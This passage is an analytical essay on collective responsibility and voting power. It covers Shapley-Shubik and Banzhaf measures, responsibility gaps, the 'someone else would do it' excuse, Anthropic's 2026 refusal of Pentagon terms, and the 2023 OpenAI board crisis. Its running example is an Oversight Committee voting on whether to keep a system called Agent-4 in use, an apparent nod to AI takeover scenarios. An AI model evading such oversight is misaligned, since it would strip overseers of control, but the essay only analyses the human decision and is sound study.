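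Shapley and Shubik's shares, unlike Banzhaf's figures, always add up to 1. Each member of the Oversight Committee would get 1/10 whether continuing required one vote or all ten. If all ten votes were required, Banzhaf's measure would give each member 1/512, because a vote to continue matters only if the other nine members also vote to continue. Shapley and Shubik's number measures how evenly the members share control, but not how likely any one member's vote is to decide the outcome.

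In the 1970s the mathematician Philip Straffin showed that a member's Shapley-Shubik share equals their chance of being pivotal in one special case, when all members have the same probability of voting yes and every value of that probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. An outsider who knows only that the committee's members think alike might reasonably put that chance at 10%, but someone who has spoken to them can make a better estimate.

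### Sharing out the result

After a vote, people often want to know how much each member contributed to the result. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) divide responsibility using the Shapley value, the general formula behind the voting measure. For each group of agents, they calculate how likely the bad outcome is if that group acts as it did and everyone else does their best to prevent it. An agent's share is the average amount by which adding that agent to a group raises this probability.

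In one example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have had a 0.2 probability of failing to stop, and the second 0.6. The chance of a crash would then have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so there is 0.88 of responsibility to divide. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was more likely to stop if it braked.

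In the race ending, this method gives each of the six members who vote to continue a 1/6 share and the four dissenters nothing. The tie rule determines whether any of the six was pivotal, but it doesn't affect the shares. If all ten had voted to continue, each would get 1/10.

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman defends a similar view of *causal contribution*, the part a cause plays in producing an outcome, whether or not the outcome depended on it alone. On his account, the causes of an outcome produce it together, and each contributes to some degree. He also argues that a wrongdoer should have to pay for a loss only to the degree that the wrong contributed to it. Since the six votes played the same role, it is natural to treat each as a sixth of the cause.

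One critic, the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, denies that causation comes in degrees. On her view, a vote either helped cause the result or it didn't, so the six can't have caused it to different degrees.

Another problem is that if shares of responsibility must add up to a fixed total, a member who wants to vote for something harmful can reduce her own share by persuading others to join her. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, make a related point about two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Many people would hold each shooter more than half as responsible as a lone killer, so either the total can exceed 100% or the shares cannot simply be added.

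Kaiserman also rejects the idea that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide among the people who caused it, which he calls the "pie fallacy." Although contribution may be a share of a whole, adding a second killer does not halve the guilt of the first.

### "It would have passed without me"

Suppose again that a tie leaves Agent-4 in use. Any one of the six members who voted to continue could have voted the other way without changing the result. If people are responsible only for outcomes they could have changed, none of the six is responsible for the decision, although nobody else made it.

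In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Neither makes him any worse off, given what the other does. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act makes no difference by itself. A voter should therefore also ask what she and the other voters will do together.

That reply needs a way to decide who belongs to the group. Otherwise a bystander could be added to the two killers, since the man would also have lived if all three had acted differently. Parfit takes the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This works for the two killers but less well for surplus votes. In the race ending, any two of the six could have stopped Agent-4 by switching together, which makes 15 different pairs, and Parfit's rule gives no way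 to choose among them. One repair is to include everyone who belongs to at least one such pair, which covers all six and leaves out the four dissenters.

A member who doubted the decision could not have changed the result by switching her vote alone, but she could have changed it by finding one colleague who shared her doubts and would switch too.

In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had to decide whether company directors could use the argument from surplus votes. Their company made leather-care sprays and had received reports of users developing coughs, fever and fluid in the lungs. At a special meeting in May 1981, the directors unanimously decided to improve the warnings on the cans rather than recall the sprays. More people then fell ill. Each director could argue that the others would have outvoted him if he had pressed for a recall.

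The court largely upheld their convictions for causing bodily injury. It reasoned that each director had a duty to do what he could to bring about a recall, and that if one could escape liability by pointing to the others' failure, all of them could. Anglo-American courts usually rule the opposite way on double failures of this kind. The German court refused to make liability depend on whether any one director could have got the sprays recalled, so its judgment doesn't imply that any of them could have.

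Another answer is to judge members by whether they used the best option they had. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, describe three people who vote by paper ballot on whether to spare a cat. All three vote to kill it. No single vote could have saved the cat or guaranteed its death, but a vote to spare it could only have helped, so all three are responsible under this *best-effort* standard.

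Voters may also try to excuse themselves by saying they expected to be outvoted. Heitzig and Hiller call such excuses "dodging" and argue that guesses about what other people will do should not lower anyone's responsibility, because those people are free to choose. On their view, a person who throws a rock at a window without knowing whether someone else has already broken it is fully responsible, even if someone has.

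Chockler and Halpern, by contrast, take account of what a person believed. Their *degree of blame* is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that a court may prefer to ask what the person should have believed. For example, a doctor who never checked a patient's blood pressure may have been unaware that a drug was dangerous for him, but she could easily have found out.

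Suppose a committee member votes to continue, each of her nine colleagues has an 80% chance of doing the same, and a tie leaves Agent-4 in use. By this measure, her degree of blame for its staying in use is about 0.27, while her chance of being pivotal is about 0.017. Most of the blame comes from votes like 8–2 and 9–1, in which more members vote to continue than are needed. The chance of being pivotal is the better guide for someone deciding whom to lobby.

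### Decisions for which nobody is responsible

Since 2025, several papers in logic and computer science have examined committees using a stricter standard. A person is responsible for an outcome only if, at some point in the process, she could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines a *responsibility gap* as the set of outcomes for which no single agent is responsible in this sense.

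Being able to guarantee a different result is a stricter condition than being pivotal. In a 6–5 vote by paper ballot, each of the six was pivotal, given how the others voted, but before the count none of them could have guaranteed a different result. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) makes the same point about a related condition, which majority voting fails even in a case where every supporter is pivotal.

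Naumov and Tao illustrate the gap with the rule for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The President has to give the order, and then two officers have to turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If they don't, nobody is responsible, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch. This holds even if the country is under nuclear attack and the President fails to order retaliation.

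They prove that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone knows what has happened so far leaves no gap in responsibility only if it is an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that however the process unfolds, one person can at some point settle the matter either way. A majority vote by paper ballot is not an elected dictatorship. In a simplified U.S. Senate of two members with a Vice President to break ties, the Vice President is responsible whenever the senators disagree, and nobody is responsible when they agree. The theorem fails once there is a third option, because one person may then be able to block any particular outcome without being able to impose one.

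Another of their examples is a dean who can make an unpopular decision herself or pass it to a committee of three. The committee members are never individually responsible for the result. The dean is responsible for every result, including those the committee chooses, because she could have decided the matter herself. If the American President could have shut Agent-4 down by his own order, he would likewise be responsible for the result, whatever the Oversight Committee decided.

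The opposite problem is that several people may be responsible for the same outcome, which makes it easy for each to blame the others. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) gives the example of a bill that Congress passes, the President vetoes, and Congress then fails to pass over the veto. Either Congress or the President could have made it law. The paper proves that when people act one after another with full information, only an elected dictatorship can rule out such overlaps. A majority vote by paper ballot also avoids them, but only because no voter is ever responsible.

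### Voting in turn

When people decide in turn, one of them can be responsible for an outcome that nobody would be responsible for if they had decided at the same time. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) imagine two factories on a river, each with enough waste to kill the fish. If the factories decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, so neither is responsible if they die. If factory B decides after factory A and knows what A did, B is responsible only if A held its waste back and B dumped anyway. If A dumps first, the fish die whatever B does, and nobody is responsible.

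Even then, A could have made sure that someone would be answerable by leaving the fish's fate to B. Jiang and Naumov call this *second-order* responsibility, meaning responsibility for nobody being responsible. For example, a conference chair who never assigns a paper to a reviewer has second-order responsibility when the paper goes unreviewed. With more people there can be third and higher orders. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* people each act once in a fixed sequence, at least one of them is always responsible at some order up to *n*.

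The order in which people choose can affect who is responsible for the outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a dance team of one woman and two men that needs a man and a woman in matching costumes. If the woman chooses her costume last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team fails. If she chooses first, either man can match her, so both men are responsible if neither does.

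Changing the order in which people decide does not always give one of them the power to guarantee an outcome. In many American states, a condemned prisoner receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses first, it could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused later, and the governor cannot overrule the board. The same problem arises in a company that withdraws a dangerous model only if its safety board and its chief executive both agree.

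The race vote can be treated as a roll call, in which the ten members vote aloud one after another. If a tie leaves Agent-4 in use, stopping it takes six votes, so a member can guarantee a stop only if five others have already voted for one. That never happens in a 6–4 vote to continue, because only four members vote to stop, and therefore nobody is responsible, whatever the order of voting.

If a tie stops Agent-4, five of the ten votes are enough to stop it. Any member who votes to continue after all four dissenters have spoken could have supplied the fifth vote, so she is responsible. If the four dissenters speak first, all six of the others are responsible, and if a dissenter speaks last, none of them is. With the same ten opinions and the same 6–4 result, anywhere from zero to six members can be responsible, depending on the order in which they speak.

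A committee can also choose a procedure that makes people responsible for the outcome it most fears. Mohsen and Naumov study procedures that leave at least *k* agents responsible for every harmful outcome, so that each acts as a check on the others. They prove that if any way of assigning the decisions achieves this, some assignment to just *k* agents does too. For example, suppose Agent-4 stays in use only if all ten members agree. Each member then has a veto, and all ten are responsible if they vote to keep Agent-4 and disaster follows.

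The same rule exposes a weakness in the strict standard. Suppose nine members vote by secret ballot to continue and one votes to stop, so work stops and a competitor takes the lead. Under that standard, the lone dissenter is not responsible for the stop, because she could not have guaranteed that the other nine would vote to continue. But they did, so her vote decided the outcome, and by the ordinary measure of leverage she was the most important member of the committee.

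## Refusing when someone else would do it

A person who refuses to carry out a task usually has less power than a member of a committee that must agree unanimously, because whoever wants the task done can ask someone else. A person's *replaceability* is the probability that someone else would have done the same thing if that person had not.

Suppose a company asks an engineer to switch off a safety filter in its AI system. She refuses, and the company turns to three colleagues who could also do it. Each has a 50% chance of agreeing, whatever the others say. Her refusal keeps the filter on only if all three refuse too. In general, if *n* other people could step in, each with independent probability *p*:

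P(the refusal prevents the act) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If three colleagues could do the job and each has a 50% chance of agreeing, her refusal succeeds 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). With only one such colleague, it would succeed half the time. Many reluctant colleagues can replace her about as reliably as a few willing ones. If ten colleagues each have a 20% chance of agreeing, her refusal succeeds about 11% of the time.

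But colleagues' decisions, like committee members' votes, tend to be correlated. If all three colleagues share a view of the filter that is equally likely to give each of them a 20% or an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three refuse rises from 12.5% to 26%. Her refusal may also change what the others do. If her reasons lower each colleague's chance of agreeing from 50% to 40%, she succeeds about 22% of the time. If the company responds with a bonus that raises that chance to 70%, she succeeds less than 3% of the time.

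A refusal can cause a delay even if it prevents nothing. If the company asks the three colleagues one at a time, and each takes a month to answer, there is a 50% chance that the filter stays on for one more month, a 25% chance of two months, and a 12.5% chance of three. There is also a 12.5% chance that it stays on permanently.

The replacement may also do the job differently. Let *H* be the harm if the engineer does it herself and *H′* the harm if someone else does:

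expected harm avoided = P(nobody steps in) × *H* + P(someone steps in) × (*H* − *H′*)

Suppose *H* is 100 and each of the three colleagues still has a 50% chance of agreeing. If they would do exactly what she would have done, refusing avoids 12.5 units of harm on average. If they would agree only to switch the filter off for a short test, which does 40 units of harm, refusing avoids 65, mostly because the test is less harmful. If they are careless and would do 120 units of harm, her refusal makes things worse by 5. Refusing breaks even when a replacement would do about 14% more harm than she would.

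### Anthropic's refusal in February 2026

Until February 2026, Claude was the only AI model on the U.S. military's classified systems. Anthropic, Claude's developer, had signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million in summer 2025. The Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes," but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In Axios' *Exclusive: Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official objected that both categories had large gray areas, and that the military could not negotiate individual uses or risk having Claude block one unexpectedly. The official also conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival models were "just behind" in specialized government work.

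By 23 February, Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses of its Grok model and signed a deal to put it on classified systems. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), nobody knew whether Grok could fully replace Claude, and one source said OpenAI was "not close" to a deal.

On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). By his account, the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk," and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its safeguards. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal departments to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. The Pentagon also announced the supply chain risk label, which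 the government had never before applied to an American company. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (2026).

The refusal did not keep AI off classified networks, and Anthropic had never aimed to do that. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Replacing Claude was slow. On 11 September, about seven months after the break, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the move was nearly complete. But Amodei had promised a smooth transition and later offered Claude at nominal cost until it was over. A slow replacement delays the work only if the person who refuses also stops working in the meantime.

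The dispute probably brought OpenAI in sooner. Axios reported that the Pentagon was speeding up talks with OpenAI and Google as it prepared for a possible break with Anthropic, and OpenAI went from "not close" to a signed agreement in about four days. The Pentagon therefore increased the number of willing replacements because it expected a refusal.

Whether the refusal changed the *terms* is harder to judge, partly because the companies describe them so differently. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says that it has the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions, and that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier classified one. Yet the contract allows "all lawful purposes," and its clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also relies on practical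 safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, it controls its own safety filters, and its staff with security clearances stay involved. It adds that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules on weapons and surveillance even if the government later loosens them.

Amodei objected that existing law permits too much. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, whatever the law allows. Kahn suggested that OpenAI's contract might only restate current law and policy, in which case it would not meet either objection.

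On 2 March, however, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased personal data. The wording addressed the gap Amodei had described four days earlier, and it is the best evidence that the refusal affected the terms. The evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI says the Pentagon had shared its aim throughout, and the company might have obtained the same wording anyway. It is also unclear whether other suppliers accepted similar limits. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) gives the standard in the May agreements as "lawful operational use," and the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complained in July that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about guardrails.

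Refusing cost Anthropic a $200 million contract, a small sum for a company that reportedly expected at least $18 billion in revenue that year. The greater danger was Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's claim that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which might have driven away major customers and investors. But according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the formal letter of 4 March was much narrower and covered only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, although a judge in a separate case had found that the Pentagon acted illegally, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

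Other companies could draw different lessons from Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon. The Next Web concluded in May that the military would replace any AI company that set limits with one that didn't. But the same article put Anthropic's value at $900 billion, up from $380 billion in February. An executive might conclude that refusing leads to a lost contract and a lawsuit, and that a company can survive both.

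### The argument from replacement

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" in his paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did this work, but says an equally able colleague will take the job if he declines. He assumes that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been, and that his refusal would change nothing.

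Glover distinguished the excuse that someone else would do it from the excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager notices what any one bandit took, but all the villagers go hungry. The small-share excuse fails if even unnoticeable harms count, because each bandit is then responsible for stealing 100 beans. This reasoning doesn't rebut the scientist's excuse, because if a colleague would do identical work in his place, he adds nothing to the harm.

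Bernard Williams published a harder case in 1973. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but the older man points out that it will continue without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who would probably pursue the work with more zeal. On a simple count of consequences, George should take the job, but Williams doubted that this could be the right answer.

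Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, applied the same reasoning to his own past. After leaving Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." There is some evidence for this, since several researchers independently worked out backpropagation, the training method that Hinton helped popularize in 1986. But few people worked on neural networks for much of his career, so although others would likely have developed the technology eventually, it might have taken them years longer without him.

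Exact replacements are rare outside philosophers' examples. A replacement may be slower, less able or more cautious, and then refusing does some good. But George's rival would be worse than George, and people who sell harmful things often say the same about their competitors. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would quickly take Britain's place and would respect humanitarian law less. This version of the argument is stronger, because it claims that taking part reduces the harm. It also needs more evidence, because the person has to show that a replacement was likely and would have behaved worse, and that he used the position to hold the work back. This defense fails for an employee who takes George's job and then works as hard as anyone else would have.

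Glover also pointed to side effects that the excuse leaves out. Refusing may encourage others to refuse, and accepting one bad job may make the next one easier to accept.

### When everyone uses the excuse

The claim that someone else will do it is often true only because other people are telling themselves the same thing.

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tested this with 252 people in Bonn. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. The other 128 decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who chose killing received €10, and one such choice was enough to kill all eight mice. The killings were real, but participants learned afterward that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died.

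Of those who decided alone, 46.0% chose to kill, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. That difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but every group contained at least one person who took the money, so all the mice in the group condition died.

A participant in a group could save the mice only if all seven others refused. With 41.4% of people refusing, the chance of that was 0.414⁷, or about 0.2%, by the formula at the start of this section. But about half of participants put their chance of being pivotal above 10%, and those who thought they were less likely to be pivotal were more likely to kill.

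Someone who would give up €50 to save the eight mice refuses the €10 if she decides alone. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that everyone else will refuse, her own refusal is worth €5 to her on average, so she takes the money. Her decision makes the others less likely to be pivotal, which gives them a better excuse to take it too. Participants valued the eight lives at an estimated €71 on average, although this figure depends on assumptions about how those values were distributed. By that estimate, the groups' result was worse by their members' own standards than if everyone had refused.

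A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer, or €120 for a group of eight. Of the participants who decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, the share rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among those who decided alone. People in the groups had just learned that someone had destroyed the donation, so they had good reason to expect that someone would do so again.

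In another version, the eight members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. In the first round, once someone had taken the money and destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who chose later took the money too. People who chose first could not say the donation was already lost, and 43.3% of them took the money, close to the figure for people deciding alone. In the second round, after most had seen the donation fail, the share rose to 76.7%.

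The effect of markets is less clear. An earlier mouse experiment, *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), compared people who decided alone with people who traded with a partner or in a larger market. People in both markets were substantially more willing to have a mouse killed, and in the larger market the price of a mouse's life fell sharply. For goods with no moral significance, the differences were small. This fits the idea that traders tell themselves someone else will make the deal, but in reply to Luetge and Rusch's critique, *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech gave two further explanations: traders learn from each other what is normal, and a buyer and a seller can share the guilt. The group experiment is better evidence about replacement, because its members neither traded nor saw what the others did.

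A shared norm may weaken the excuse that someone else would do it. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) tested whether people act more selfishly when a competitor could step in. Their results are consistent with the idea that a clear norm against the selfish act limits this effect. They were more confident in a 2017 version of the paper, which said that people did not use the excuse at all where such a norm existed. If norms do have this effect, they also make refusals more effective, because others are less willing to step in.

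### Whether making no difference is an excuse

If the replacement really is certain and identical, the remaining dispute is over the first premise, that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse. Derek Parfit's two shooters, from the previous section, are a problem for this premise because each could say that the other would have killed the man anyway. Williams objected for another reason. He argued that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, rather than for what others do, and that a moral theory damages George's integrity if it tells him to set aside his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans change which act has the best consequences. Glover was wary of making this an absolute rule, because a person might then protect his own integrity while others suffer for it. For example, George's refusal would not help the victims of a deadlier weapon developed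 by his zealous rival.

Andrew Fastow, the Enron chief financial officer who went to prison for his part in the company's fraud, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."

Most people seem to take a position in between. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked people about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Participants saw who had helped and how many others in each trade could have stepped in, then rated each helper's responsibility for the finished ship from 0 to 100. Other participants judged a machine that needed three kinds of gear, some with spares. The researchers predicted that ratings would fall as replaceability rose, and calculated replaceability as the chance that at least one possible replacement was available.

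The first experiment, with 100 people, varied the number of replacements from zero to three. Ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, and the first replacement lowered them the most. The model's predictions for the craftspeople correlated almost perfectly with the average ratings (r = 0.99). But for 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople, a simpler model that gave every helper equal responsibility fitted better.

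Those results could also mean that people divide responsibility according to how many workers they see, so the second experiment varied how busy the replacements were. A helper with four replacements got an average rating of 63.3 when the replacements were mostly free and 69.5 when they were mostly busy. The difference is small, but the number of workers can't explain it, because that number was the same in both cases.

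The third experiment, with 100 Stanford students, also varied how likely the actual helper had been to help. One existing theory predicts that people will give less responsibility to someone who was always going to help, because it is harder to imagine that person not helping. Participants instead gave more responsibility to helpers that had been more likely to help. This effect was clear for gears, with sturdy ones rated more responsible than brittle ones, but too uncertain to establish for people.

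In *Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'*, Wu and Gerstenberg later corrected their description of the method. They had assigned the first 50 participants in each experiment to judge people and the next 50 to judge gears, instead of assigning them at random. This weakens comparisons between people and gears, but not the main result, since each participant rated helpers with different numbers of replacements. A more important limit is that the experiments did not test blame for harm, which is what the excuse is usually about, because every ship got built and every machine worked.

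Participants gave replaceable people less credit but left them most of it. In the model fitted to the first experiment, a craftsperson nobody could replace scores about 88, and one who would certainly have been replaced scores about 60. If blame works the same way, someone in George's position could expect people to blame him only somewhat less for taking the job, even though his refusal would have prevented nothing.

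Replaceability may also help explain why formal deciders attract so much credit and blame. Wu and Gerstenberg cite earlier research in which people held the person who made a decision more responsible than the person who carried it out. They suggest that the second person may seem easier to replace, since the decider could have found someone else to do it. But in a real company, the person who carries out a decision can be harder to replace than the decider, for example when only one engineer knows how to launch a system and any of five executives could sign the order.

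## Holding authority without controlling the result

A company can usually replace one engineer who refuses an order, but it can't replace nearly all of its engineers at once. An order that nearly all of them refuse will therefore fail, even if the person who gave it had the authority to give it. Formal deciders can also lose control less visibly, by approving proposals they don't know enough to judge.

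*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In a company, for example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

### Approving what someone else has chosen

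Aghion and Tirole model a superior and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and a blind choice is too risky for either of them. The superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. The subordinate then makes a proposal and the superior decides.

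If the superior knows what the projects are worth, she picks her favorite, whatever he proposes. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favorite, and she approves it because she expects it to be better than nothing. If neither knows, nothing happens. The chances are:

- she picks her favorite: *E*
- she approves his favorite: (1 − *E*) × *e*
- nothing happens: (1 − *E*) × (1 − *e*)

Suppose *E* is 20% and *e* is 90%. The subordinate then gets his favorite approved 72% of the time, although the superior signs every decision and could overrule him. She would be worse off if she overruled him blindly. If his favorite is worth, on average, 70% as much to her as her own, approving his proposals gives her about 70% of the most she could get (0.2 + 0.72 × 0.7), while rejecting everything she hadn't checked herself would give her 20%.

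The supervisor could check more, but she gains less from checking the better her subordinate is at his job. Her supervision also discourages him from looking for projects if she will probably choose a different one.

The more people a superior oversees, the less she knows about each one's work. Suppose she has a 60% chance of learning what she needs to know about each subordinate's projects when she has two subordinates, and a 10% chance when she has twelve. If each subordinate still has a 90% chance of knowing, and gets his way when he knows and she doesn't, he gets his way 36% of the time in the small department and 81% of the time in the large one. Aghion and Tirole argue that some overload is useful. A superior who is plainly too busy to interfere gives her subordinates a reason to show initiative, but they might not believe a promise to leave them alone.

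Deadlines also shift control from superiors to subordinates. If a product will be obsolete in a few months, each week of checking uses up much of its useful life, so the superior checks less. Similarly, directors who first look at the annual report when it arrives for approval usually have too little time to do anything but approve it.

A subordinate may also keep his superior ignorant on purpose. If their interests differ enough, she would use what she learned to overrule him.

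### The OpenAI board in November 2023

OpenAI's board was in much the same position before it dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Former director Helen Toner testified in 2026 that she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, this didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives other examples. Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

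Executives below the board had similar trouble. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She testified that she believed he was not telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

On paper, the board was very powerful. It ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, so Microsoft, which had invested billions, could not vote the directors out. A majority of directors could remove a colleague in writing, without a meeting or any warning. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held two of the six seats. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the other four directors, Toner, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, signed a document on 16 November dismissing Altman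 as chief executive. They announced the dismissal the next day. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024.

The directors could use their authority because insiders had started giving them information. Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying." Most of its screenshots came from Murati. Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

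But the board depended heavily on what insiders chose to tell it. Sutskever testified that he had not checked Murati's accounts with the other people involved, and that he knew of no director who had. WilmerHale found that the board had acted without a full inquiry. In the model's terms, the directors switched from approving one subordinate's proposals to approving another's. This description is probably too harsh on Toner, who had caught some of the discrepancies herself, but it fits what is known about the memo.

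Sutskever said he had kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Secrecy may have been the only way to reach a decision, but it also kept the directors from learning how others would react. They gave no notice to the people whose cooperation they needed. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilize the company, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

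The board made Murati interim chief executive, and she began working to bring Altman back. On Sunday 19 November the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

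The directors seem to have considered a merger that would have given them what they lacked, a management willing to carry on without Altman. By Sutskever's account, they spoke that weekend with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports that Anthropic was excited by the idea at first, but practical obstacles soon ended the talks. Toner disputes part of this account, and Marketing AI Institute quotes her denying that she arranged the call or that the other directors supported a merger.

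On 21 November, four days after announcing the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back.

### Who was pivotal for the dismissal and the reversal

Dismissing Altman required the agreement of four of the six directors. He and Brockman were very unlikely to support it, so each of the four who signed was needed. Three earlier directors had made the dismissal possible by leaving the board in 2023. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had seen no chance of doing so until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman.

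Murati had no vote, but without her the memo would have contained much less evidence. It is uncertain whether the four directors would still have acted. Toner called Murati's conversations with them a significant factor in their decision, but Sutskever already wanted Altman gone, and the other three had their own complaints.

The employees were pivotal for the reversal only as a group, because more than 700 signed the letter and it would have been just as threatening with one name fewer. Other laboratories would have hired many of OpenAI's researchers (Murati worried about losing them to Google DeepMind and Elon Musk), but Nadella gave the employees a place to go together by offering to hire all of them and let them keep working for Altman.

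Toner and Murati disagree about much of that weekend, but both describe Murati as decisive to the outcome. Toner testified that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner thought Murati could have legitimized the dismissal by telling her staff how much her own complaints had contributed to it. Murati said at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't moved quickly to get Altman back, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

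Toner and Murati both have reasons to put it this way. Toner's version takes some of the blame off the board, and Murati's presents her change of sides as a rescue. Murati's influence was probably greatest in the first two days, when employees had heard only a vague announcement and she was formally in charge. Once Microsoft had made its offer and hundreds of people had signed, changing sides would have achieved less.

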